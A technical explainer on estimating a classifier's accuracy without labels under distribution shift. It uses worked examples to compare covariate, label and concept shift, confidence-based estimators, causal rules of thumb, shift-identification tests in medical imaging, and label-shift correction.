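# Estimating a model's accuracy without labels when the type of distribution shift or the type of input data is known

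## Why accuracy cannot be estimated without labels unless something is assumed

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a trained model is right on new, unlabelled data. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input, such as an X-ray image or a customer record, one label from a fixed list. Its developers measure its accuracy on labelled test data before release, but that figure may no longer hold if a second hospital starts using the model, customers change their habits, or someone replaces the camera.

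Labelling a fresh sample would let engineers measure a model's accuracy on new data, but labels can be slow or expensive to get. For example, fraud may come to light only through a later chargeback, and loan default shows up months after the lending decision (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Engineers without labels often track changes in the inputs instead, although these changes correlate only weakly with loss of performance. An estimate of accuracy would be more useful, but every way of producing one without labels requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

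### The task and its notation

The model f is fixed; the aim is to measure it, and nobody retrains it along the way. The user has a source sample, which consists of labelled examples (x, y) from a distribution P, where x is an input and y its true label. These should be examples that the model did not see in training. The user also has a target sample, which consists of inputs x alone from a distribution Q. The number to estimate is the target accuracy

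Acc(Q) = Q(f(x) = y),

the probability that the model's label matches the true one on an input from the target. The source accuracy, Acc(P), needs no estimation theory: the user counts correct answers in the source sample. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, and without it the two accuracies are equal.

This setup assumes that the labelled examples represent the source. In medicine they may not, because doctors learn the outcome only for patients they chose to test or treat. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses this problem together with a change of hospital, and its method needs extra assumptions to handle the missing outcomes.

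### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The common types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays put.

**Covariate shift** changes the mix of inputs but not the probability of each label given the input, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose a diagnostic model was tested at a clinic with mostly young patients and is now used at one with mostly old patients. This is covariate shift if patients of the same age with the same symptoms have the same chance of disease at both clinics. The definition is only useful if there is also support overlap, which means that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If no patient over 80 visited the first clinic, the source sample provides no evidence of how well the model works for them.

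**Label shift** changes the class proportions but not the distribution of inputs within each class: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). It is also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier used during a pandemic. Many more patients have viral pneumonia than before, but the disease looks the same in the lungs of those who have it.

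**Concept shift** changes the probability of a label given the same input, so Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, a loan applicant in a recession is more likely to default than one who filled in an identical form during a boom, because the form doesn't record the state of the economy.

**Subpopulation shift** keeps the same groups in both samples but in different proportions. If g is the group, then Q(g) ≠ P(g), while Q(x, y | g) = P(x, y | g). For example, a filter for abusive comments might be tested mainly on posts by adults, then used on a forum where teenagers write most of the posts. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that performance can easily drop when groups that were rare in the training data dominate the test data.

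These definitions overlap. Subpopulation shift is label shift when the groups are the classes, and covariate shift when the input determines the group. When the input does not determine the group, a change in group proportions can alter Q(y | x), which looks like concept shift to anyone who sees only inputs and labels.

### The same data, two different accuracies

In a simple example, the input is either a or b, and the two are equally common in the source. The label is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), with P(y=1 | a) = 0.9 and P(y=1 | b) = 0.3. The model predicts 1 on a and 0 on b, so it is right on 90% of the a's and 70% of the b's, and its source accuracy is 80%. The target sample has no labels, and a makes up only 25% of its inputs.

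If the change is a covariate shift, the model is still right on 90% of the a's and 70% of the b's, and only their shares differ. The target accuracy is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75.

Now suppose the shift is a label shift, so the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. In the source, 60% of examples are positive. Input a occurs in 75% of the positives (0.45 out of 0.60) and 12.5% of the negatives (0.05 out of 0.40). Let q be the unknown share of positives in the target. The share of a in the target is then 0.75q + 0.125(1 − q), and setting this equal to the observed 0.25 gives q = 0.2. The model still gets 75% of positives and 87.5% of negatives right, so its target accuracy is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.85.

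| | Source | Target, if covariate shift | Target, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that are a | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of positives | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| Accuracy on a | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on b | 70% | 70% | 93.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75% | 85% |

The source and target samples are the same in both cases, but one assumption implies that the model's accuracy has fallen by five points and the other that it has risen by five points. A user deciding whether to withdraw the model could therefore withdraw it when it has improved or keep it when it has become worse.

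The names of the shifts can mislead, because each type is defined by the factor that stays fixed. In the table, covariate shift lowers the share of positives from 60% to 45%, so a change in class proportions does not prove label shift. Label shift changes the probability of a positive label given input a from 0.9 to 0.6.

If the user assumes nothing, the range widens from 75% to 85% to 0% to 100%. The target sample shows how common a and b are, but it doesn't limit Q(y | a) or Q(y | b). Accuracy is 0% if every a is now negative and every b positive, and 100% if every a is positive and every b negative.

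### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is not limited to small examples. Even when the source distribution P(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs Q(x) are known exactly, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible Q(y | x).

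If only one Q(y | x) is possible, combining it with the known Q(x) gives the whole target distribution, from which the accuracy of any model can be calculated. Now suppose that two candidates, Q and Q′, both fit everything the user knows but give different label probabilities for some inputs. If there are two classes, a model can predict, for each of those inputs, the label that is less likely under Q than under Q′. That model has lower accuracy under Q than under Q′. The user has the same information in both cases, so no procedure can return the right accuracy in both.

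Estimating the accuracy of any given classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the target, since both require Q(y | x). For one particular model, however, the disagreements between Q and Q′ might cancel, and an assumption about the model can partly replace an assumption about the shift.

Garg and colleagues apply the result to the choice between covariate and label shift. In their example, the inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and the target mixes the same two curves in new proportions. The user can reweight the source errors by Q(x)/P(x), which is correct under covariate shift, or by Q(y)/P(y), which is correct under label shift. The two calculations generally give different answers, so a method that is consistent under one assumption is wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues write that the answers differ for every classifier, but this claim is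 slightly too strong and comes from a sign error in the derivation. The answers are the same if the classes are equally common in the source and the model draws its boundary midway between the curves. The error does not affect the general theorem.

More unlabelled data will not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a related problem, in which a model returns a set of plausible labels that should contain the true one at a stated rate for every class. The paper constructs two targets with identical inputs but different hidden labels, and proves that no rule can work for both without target labels. Even unlimited target inputs would determine only Q(x), which is the same for both targets. According to the paper, assumptions such as covariate or label shift help by ruling out some of the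 targets that fit the observations.

A true assumption can shrink the set and still leave the accuracy undetermined. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) describes the case where inputs and labels are independent in the source. A label shift then leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the target sample contains no information about the shift. In the example above, this would happen if a were equally common among positives and negatives, and the equation for q would then have no unique solution.

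### What a wrong assumption costs in practice

Leest and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity in real data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how active they have been. When recorded activity falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will actually leave. Or a step in the data pipeline may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case their habits and risk of leaving are unchanged.

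The researchers simulated both causes and tried two estimators of the model's F1 score on each. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its alarms that are correct. The first estimator, importance weighting, counts labelled source examples more heavily when their inputs are more common in the target, and it is correct under covariate shift. The second used optimal transport, which pairs each target input with a labelled source example and copies the label over. It suits a fault that changes the recorded values but not the true outcomes.

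A method with the wrong assumption can be worse than the old accuracy figure it was meant to replace. When behaviour had really changed, importance weighting missed the true score by 0.01 on average and optimal transport by 0.41, while assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of 0.12. When the pipeline had failed, optimal transport had the smallest error at 0.05, followed by assuming no change at 0.09 and importance weighting at 0.16. With both causes at once, assuming no change beat both estimators.

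### Estimators that use only the model's outputs

Several popular methods do not require the user to specify the type of shift. They use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. These methods also rest on an assumption, but it is about the model's confidence. Three of them are explained here because researchers often use them for comparison.

The assumption concerns calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if, for every value of s, a fraction s of the answers it gives with confidence s are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Because calibration is specific to a distribution, a model can be well calibrated on the source and badly overconfident on the target. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks seldom stay calibrated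 on data from a new domain.

**Average confidence (AC)** estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence over the target sample. If the model labels 1,000 target inputs with a mean confidence of 0.83, the estimate is 83%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that this estimate is unbiased when the model is calibrated on the target. Accuracy is the average, over confidence levels, of how often the model is right at each level, and under perfect calibration that frequency equals the confidence level. When calibration fails, the full calibration error carries over into the estimate. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that AC overestimated accuracy on shifted images because of such miscalibration. *Label-Free Performance Estimation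 of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that AC was also more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than a rival method that used the class proportions of the training data as its reference.

**Difference of confidences (DoC)**, which Guillory and colleagues introduced, starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence. Writing Conf(P) and Conf(Q) for the mean confidence on source and target, the estimate is

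Acc(P) − [Conf(P) − Conf(Q)].

If a model has 80% accuracy and 90% mean confidence on the source, and 84% mean confidence on the target, AC estimates its target accuracy as 84%. DoC subtracts the six-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy and estimates 74%, which corrects for the model's ten points of overconfidence on the source. This estimate is right if the model is equally overconfident on the target, and too high if the shift makes it more overconfident. (The DoC formula in the paper by Garg and colleagues has the two confidence terms reversed.) Guillory and colleagues also describe a version that learns, from shifted datasets with known accuracy, how much accuracy to deduct for a given fall in confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues note that a relation learned on artificial shifts is not guaranteed to hold for a real one.

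**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, proposed by Garg and colleagues, estimates the target error as the share of target inputs that score below a threshold set on source data. The score is either the model's confidence or the negative entropy of its output probabilities, which is high when the probability is concentrated on few labels. The user chooses the threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. If a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 source examples, 200 examples score below the threshold. The estimate can be correct even if confidence does not equal the probability of being right, but on the target, as many wrong answers must score above the threshold as right answers score below it, so that the two kinds of mistake cancel. Garg and colleagues describe a simple case in which this condition fails and ATC overestimates the accuracy, because the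 target inputs of each class lie closer to the boundary between the classes than the source inputs did.

The two-input example illustrates the hidden assumptions. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 on a and 0.7 on b, which is perfectly calibrated on the source. The mean confidence on the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75, so AC gives 75%. DoC also gives 80 − 5 = 75%. These estimates are correct under covariate shift but ten points too low under label shift. ATC needs a way to break ties, because with only two confidence values no threshold leaves exactly 20% of the source below it. If tiny random differences break the ties, two-fifths of the b's fall below the threshold. Since b's make up three-quarters of the target inputs, ATC estimates the error at 30% and the accuracy at 70%, which is wrong under both covariate shift and label shift.

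AC can still fail under covariate shift. It works here because the confidence on each input equals the true probability of being right on that input. Real models give the same confidence to many inputs, some easier than others, and a model that is calibrated only on average over those inputs can lose its calibration when the mix changes. The user also can't easily check whether the model is still calibrated on the target data. Moreo proved that, for two-class problems, a perfect method for calibrating a model on unlabelled target data would yield a perfect method for estimating its accuracy, and vice versa.

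### Two sorts of extra knowledge

Knowledge from outside the two samples can make the estimate possible. For example, a person might state that only the class proportions have changed, that only the mix of inputs has changed, or that the change concerns a few attributes they can name. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that only the class proportions may change within each known group, such as each sex. The target error can then be calculated from the model's error rates for each group in the source, the size of each group in the target, and the share of positives in each target group, which can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

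To use such a method, the user must assume something about how the data were generated, and usually needs supporting information, such as records of group membership or evidence that the target contains no inputs absent from the source. The two samples alone cannot establish the assumption. Ulichney and Coston note that no one can test the covariate-shift assumption directly on the data available before deployment. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that guarantees in the theory of learning across distributions depend on how well one classifier could fit both the source and target labels, which generally cannot be estimated without target labels.

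Unlabeled data can occasionally rule out an assumed type of shift. In the two-input example, label shift can only produce targets in which input a makes up between 12.5% and 75% of the inputs, so a target with 90% could not come from label shift. A target with 25% is compatible with both label shift and covariate shift, so the user has to consider how the data were produced. Moreo's rule of thumb is that covariate shift is typical where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes the marks on an X-ray.

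The other kind of knowledge concerns the type of input. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone blurs it, darkens it or turns it slightly, so the user can measure the model's accuracy on many altered copies without labelling them again. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes how Deng and Zheng used this fact in 2021. They transformed a labelled image set into many shifted versions with known accuracy, then trained a regression model to predict accuracy from the features of a dataset. The user doesn't have to specify the type of shift, but does need labelled inputs to alter, alterations that leave the correct label unchanged, and enough computing time to run the model on every copy. They must also assume that the relation between shift and accuracy in the altered copies holds for the real target. Garg and colleagues object that producing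 copies for which it holds can take considerable prior knowledge of the shift.

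## Finding out what kind of shift has happened

To choose an assumption, a user should first work out how the inputs and labels are produced, then look for records of what changed between source and target, and finally run statistical tests. Tests come last because they can rule out very little and, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes, cannot confirm covariate or label shift without target labels.

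### The causal rule of thumb

Moreo's rule of thumb is that covariate shift is typical where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input. It rests on the idea that a cause and the process that turns it into an effect tend to change separately. A pandemic changes how many people have pneumonia but not how pneumonia affects a lung, so it produces a label shift. When the label is a radiologist's outline of a tumour on a brain scan, the input causes the label. If the hospital starts to scan older patients, the mix of scans changes, but the radiologist would still draw the same outline on the same scan, so P(y | x) is unchanged and the shift is a covariate shift.

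*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of assuming the wrong kind of shift. A pneumonia classifier is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and later it starts to flag 5% of patients. Suppose its only input is whether the patient has a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic a much larger share of coughing patients have it, so P(y | x) rises. An estimate that assumes covariate shift will be wrong, because covariate shift means that P(y | x) stays the same.

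*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a simple test for whether the image causes the label, which is to ask whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing the image could change an outline drawn by hand, so the image causes that label. It could not change a laboratory result from a tissue sample, so in that case the disease causes both the result and the look of the image.

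The likely kind of shift can differ for the same set of images, because it depends on how people produced the labels. If the labels for photographs of skin lesions are biopsy results, label shift is plausible. If they are a dermatologist's visual ratings of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the photograph causes the label and covariate shift is the better guess. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify. The image seems to cause them, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests, perhaps more than on the scan.

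Correctly identifying whether images cause labels or labels cause images narrows down the kind of shift but doesn't settle it. If images cause labels, the population may have changed (covariate shift), or two centres may label the same scan differently (concept shift). If labels cause images, the prevalence of the disease may have changed, or the disease may look different. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for different labelling policies or a change in how the disease looks without strong assumptions about how the change works.

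Broad classes can also make another kind of shift look like label shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of ecologists who count plankton in photographs and group the species into larger classes. If one species blooms, its class becomes more common, which looks like label shift. But that species also makes up more of its class, so the typical member of the class looks different and P(x | y) has changed, whereas label shift would hold if the labels recorded the species.

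The rule also assumes that one of the two variables causes the other, but sometimes an unrecorded factor, such as poverty, affects both. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in such a factor a confounder shift. This shift can change both the distribution of the inputs and P(y | x), even if every causal mechanism works as before.

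The choice between label-shift and covariate-shift methods matters less when each possible input can belong to only one class. P(y | x) is then always 0 or 1, and a change in class proportions does not affect it. As González and colleagues note, such a change is both a label shift and a covariate shift, so methods for either should give the right answer.

### Records of what changed

The next step is to find out what changed between the two samples. Castro and colleagues recommend comparing the patients, the rules for including them, the scanners and imaging protocols, and how annotators assigned the labels. They then advise drawing a diagram that shows which variables affect which and marks the suspected changes, so that the user's colleagues can dispute it.

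Some changes show up only in such records. Butler and colleagues mention that the clinical criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In both cases the same patient would get a different label after the change. This is concept shift, and the inputs may look the same as before.

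Changes in the population are usually easier to find, but several often occur together. Suppose general practices start using a model built on hospital admissions. Fewer of their patients are seriously ill, which suggests label shift. But patients with the disease also tend to be at an earlier stage, so their symptoms differ from those of hospital patients with the same diagnosis, and P(x | y) changes too. Butler and colleagues write that such joint shifts, in which several parts of the distribution change at once, are more common than not in healthcare.

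New equipment deserves special care because it can change P(y | x) as well as the distribution of the inputs. Butler and colleagues describe an imaginary sepsis model that does badly at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the analysts try importance weighting, which barely helps. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. For instance, if a new thermometer reads half a degree too high, a recorded 38.0 °C belongs to a patient at 37.5 °C, who is less likely to have an infection. The faulty data pipeline in the churn experiment by Leest and colleagues broke the covariate-shift assumption in the same way.

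The terminology makes this mistake easy. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as a covariate shift, and researchers in medical imaging often do the same with a new scanner. Under the definition used here, either change is a covariate shift only if the same recorded input still has the same label probabilities. A difference in how the images look does not show that this condition holds.

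The way people collected the source sample can also create a shift. Castro and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the collectors chose examples by their inputs, for instance by discarding blurry scans, P(y | x) is the same in the source as in the full population.
- If they chose by label, for instance to balance the classes, P(x | y) is the same.
- If the choice depended on both, neither is safe, because the selection itself can create an association between input and label.

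### How common concept shift is

When the records are sparse, it helps to know which shifts are common for the type of data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, studies this for tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded attributes. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records, and mostly compares one state or city with another. The researchers had labels for both sides, so they could split each loss of accuracy into two parts. They reweighted both samples towards the inputs that the samples shared. If the model still did worse on the reweighted target sample, the difference had to come from a change in P(y | x). They attributed the rest of the loss to the change in inputs.

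Concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. A model that predicts income lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, about nine of them because of concept shift. On taxi data, concept shift caused the whole 16.1-point loss between New York and Bogotá. The main exception was a change over time. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift caused only 13% of that loss. The same group later extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift was still the most common kind in the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

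Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the reason. A census form, like the loan form in a recession, does not record the local economy, on which incomes depend. A photograph or a review, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) adds that people label images consistently. These are reasonable grounds to expect covariate shift to dominate in images and text, but WhyShift did not measure shifts in either. The arguments are weaker where experts disagree about labels, as with medical scans graded under different policies.

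The 87% figure covers only pairs with a large loss and mostly compares places, so it is not the share of all tabular shifts. When Liu and colleagues moved from the largest to the smallest demographic group within popular datasets, such as from white men to non-white women, P(y | x) stayed mostly the same.

For images and text, covariate or label shift is a reasonable starting assumption, depending on whether the input causes the label or the reverse. For a table from a new place, concept shift is the better default unless there is a case that the columns contain the main causes of the label. A method for covariate shift would have missed most of the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting the missing variable, if it can be identified, or labelling some target data. They found that even a small labelled target sample helped considerably when choosing models.

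### What unlabelled data can settle

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) notes that standard two-sample tests, which check whether two samples could come from the same distribution, are enough for this. Telling which kind of shift produced the change is harder.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift, as in the two-input example, because label shift requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes:

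Q(x) = Σ_y Q(y) P(x | y).

With two classes, the only unknown on the right is the share of positives, q. Suppose a model gives low, middle or high scores. In the source, 10% of positives score low, 30% middle and 60% high, while for negatives the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Under label shift, 30% of the target must then get a middle score, whatever the value of q. If 50% do, a change in class proportions can't explain it, so the label shift assumption is false.

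Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned this into a statistical test for two classes. It works on a score computed from each input, such as the model's probability for the positive class, so it can handle images and other complex inputs. The user finds the q for which the mixture of source scores comes closest to the target scores, and records the remaining distance. Some distance will arise by chance. To see how much, the user simulates many pairs of samples in which label shift holds and calculates the distance for each. The p-value is the share of simulated distances at least as large as the real one. (The published pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round.)

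In simulations the test usually detected violations of label shift, but it can miss some. In one set-up, source scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for negatives and on 2 for positives, and 60% of the target is positive. If the target's negatives also move to 2, all target scores follow the same distribution as the source positives. The mixture with q = 1 then fits perfectly, so the test does not reject label shift, although 40% of the target is negative. A covariate shift can also pass the test if it happens to produce inputs that fit a mixture, so passing does not prove label shift.

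Some tests with similar names don't identify the type of shift. For example, Lipton and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class in the source and in the target. They prove that if the shift is a label shift, a difference means the class proportions have changed. But a covariate shift can also change the predictions, so a difference is no evidence for label shift over covariate shift.

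There is no comparable check for covariate shift, because unlabelled data can never refute it. Any target inputs that also occur in the source can be given the label probabilities they had there, which produces a covariate shift that fits the unlabelled data exactly. The assumption places no constraint on inputs that do not occur in the source. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift can take arbitrary values for such inputs, because the source does not define P(y | x) for them. The paper's own measure instead compares the labels of nearby source and target inputs, but it needs labels from both samples.

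Concept shift may be undetectable from the inputs. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the inputs have the same distribution in both samples but the target labels could be anything. A monitor that checks only the inputs can therefore miss a large drop in accuracy.

### Identifying the shift in medical images

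*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) partly automates the identification of shift type. Its procedure classifies a detected shift as prevalence shift (the paper's term for label shift), covariate shift, or a mixture of the two. The procedure needs the deployed classifier, a labelled source sample and unlabelled target images.

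1. **Detect a difference.** One test compares the classifier's output probabilities on source and target, class by class. Another compares image features, which are numerical summaries produced by a second neural network. If neither finds a significant difference, after a correction for running several tests, the procedure stops.
2. **Estimate the target prevalence.** A prevalence estimator works out the class proportions in the target from the classifier's outputs, on the assumption of label shift.
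3. **Adjust the source.** The user resamples the source images so that their class proportions match the estimate.
4. **Compare the features again.** If they no longer differ significantly, the verdict is prevalence shift. Otherwise some covariate shift is present.
5. **Compare the outputs again.** If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, the verdict is a mixed shift. In all other cases it is covariate shift alone.

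The procedure needs both tests because each misses changes that the other finds. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women. On mammograms, it detected only 25% of scanner changes with 250 target exams, while feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the feature network had random weights. But feature tests detected less than half of the prevalence shifts on average. With 1,000 target images, the two kinds of test together detected over 80% of shifts of nearly every kind.

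Features from networks trained on unlabeled images detected changes in the sex ratio better than the diagnostic classifier's own features. One such network, trained on ordinary photographs, worked well, so a hospital does not have to train its own.

The researchers used two chest X-ray datasets (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), a mammography dataset (EMBED) and a set of retinal photographs from three sources (RETINA). They created shifts by resampling the test images, for example to include more scans from one scanner, and repeated each experiment 200 times. Roschewitz and colleagues report these averages:

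| Shift created | Target images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (EMBED: 250 exams) | 89% |
| Sex ratio and prevalence | 1,000 | RSNA 97%, PadChest 75% |
| Scanner or site, and prevalence | 1,000 | RETINA 100%, PadChest 77%, EMBED 79% |

These rates come from experiments in which the right answer was always one of the procedure's possible outputs. A hospital may face a concept shift, which is not one of them. A finding of prevalence shift means that the tests found no remaining difference in features, but the target sample may have been too small to reveal one.

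Users should treat a finding of covariate shift with even more caution. It is good evidence against pure label shift, but it does not show that P(y | x) stayed the same, because a change in how a disease looks could produce the same finding. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot distinguish a new patient population from a new scanner, and they suggest adding patient and scanner records. Whether importance weighting is appropriate depends on that distinction, so the user should check the records before reweighting.

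### Choosing an assumption

If covariate shift and label shift both remain plausible, the user can compute an estimate under each. A large gap between the estimates, like the ten points in the two-input example, means the choice of assumption matters and some target labels are probably worth collecting. A small gap does not guarantee that either estimate is accurate, because both assumptions may be wrong.

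| What is known | Defensible assumption | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input, only the class proportions seem to have changed, and the mixture test does not reject label shift | Label shift | Estimate the target class proportions and reweight the recall of each class |
| The input causes or fully determines the label, equipment and labelling rules are the same, and the source covers the target inputs | Covariate shift | Importance weighting |
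| The change concerns a few attributes that someone can name, such as age group or region | Stable P(x, y) within each group | Reweight the accuracy of each group, using records or slicing functions |
| A device, file format or data pipeline changed in a known way | The change alters the recorded inputs but not the true labels | Reproduce the change on labelled source data and measure accuracy |
| The inputs are images, text or speech, and the cause of the change is unknown | Accuracy responds to artificial changes as it does to the real one | Methods built for that type of input, such as a meta-dataset of altered images |
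| Labelling rules changed, or a table from a new place lacks important causes of the label | None of the above; concept shift is likely | Label a target sample |

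## When only the class proportions have changed

Under label shift, a user can estimate the target accuracy by first estimating each class's share of the target data, then averaging the model's recall over the classes with those shares as weights. The recall of a class is the fraction of its examples that the model labels correctly. Both steps need only a labelled source sample and the model's predictions on the target data.

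### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

For any target, accuracy is the sum over classes of the class's share times its recall:

Acc(Q) = Σ_y Q(y) · Q(f(x) = y | y).

Under label shift, each class's recall is the same in the target as in the source. The model's prediction depends only on the input, and the distribution of inputs within each class doesn't change, so the distribution of predictions within each class doesn't either. Lipton and colleagues prove this as the first step of their method. The same is true of specific mistakes, so a model that labels 3% of cats as dogs in the source will do the same in the target. The user can therefore measure the recalls on the source, and only the class shares Q(y) remain unknown.

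Suppose a model has a recall of 0.9 on positives and 0.8 on negatives. Its accuracy is 85% on source data that is half positive, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82% on target data that is 20% positive. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, show that with two classes, any change in the class proportions changes the accuracy unless the two recalls are equal.

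The change in class proportions can also reverse which of two models is more accurate. A second model with recalls of 0.7 for positives and 0.9 for negatives has 80% accuracy on the same source, where the first model is more accurate. In the target with 20% positives, the second model reaches 86% and the first 82%. For this reason, Volpi and colleagues propose keeping several trained models and choosing the one with the highest estimated accuracy for each new batch of data.

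Under label shift, accuracy is an average of the class recalls weighted by the class proportions, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest recall. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out the lower limit, which the model reaches if every target example belongs to the class with the lowest recall. The first model above will have between 80% and 90% accuracy whatever the class proportions, so if 80% is good enough, the user doesn't need to estimate them. With many classes the range is often too wide to help, because a single class with a recall of 30% brings the lower limit down to 30%. Rough knowledge of the proportions narrows the range. If between 10% and 30% of the target examples are positive, the first model's accuracy is between 81% and 83%.

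These limits do not apply to precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. If only 1% of the target is positive, the first model's precision is about 4%, even though its accuracy is still 80%.

### When the class proportions are known

Sometimes the user knows the class proportions and can go straight to the second step. In 2010, Donmez and colleagues studied accuracy estimation with known proportions. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) suggests that in medicine the proportions may come from patient records or epidemiological research.

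Godau and colleagues tested how much this matters on 30 medical image classification tasks. They measured each model's accuracy on a test set with equally common classes, then on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Accuracy differed between the two by up to 18 percentage points, and by up to 41 points for recalibrated models. They recommend replacing accuracy with expected cost, which weights each kind of mistake by its cost and by how common the true class is in the target. If all mistakes have the same cost, expected cost is one minus the accuracy given by the formula above. The estimate remained reliable when the researchers added random errors to the class proportions.

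Recalibrating a model for the new proportions, or moving its decision threshold, changes the labels it assigns, so the user should measure its recalls again.

### Estimating the proportions from the model's predictions

The share of target examples that the model labels positive is a poor estimate of the share that are actually positive, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. But the user can measure how often the model makes each mistake on the source data and correct for both.

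Take the first model again. Its recall on positives is 0.9, and its false positive rate, the share of negatives that it labels positive, is 0.2. It labels 34% of the target positive. If q is the true share of positives, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34,

which gives q = (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.20. The table shows what this means for the model's performance, with each cell given as a share of all examples.

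| | Source, 50% positive | Target, 20% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled positive | 45% | 18% |
| Positives labelled negative | 5% | 2% |
| Negatives labelled positive | 10% | 16% |
| Negatives labelled negative | 40% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% |
| Precision | 82% | 53% |

Accuracy falls by only three points, but nearly half of the model's alarms are now false. A team that follows up every alarm would notice that the model has become much worse.

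With more than two classes, the user solves one equation per class. Each entry Rᵢⱼ of the confusion matrix R is the share of class j examples that the model labels i. If c is the list of predicted class shares in the target and q is the list of true shares, then c = Rq, so q = R⁻¹c when R is invertible.

Researchers have discovered this correction several times. In quantification, the study of how to estimate class proportions, researchers call it adjusted classify and count. Lipton and colleagues called it Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) and learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. They proved that the estimate converges to the true proportions as the samples grow, and they bounded its error.

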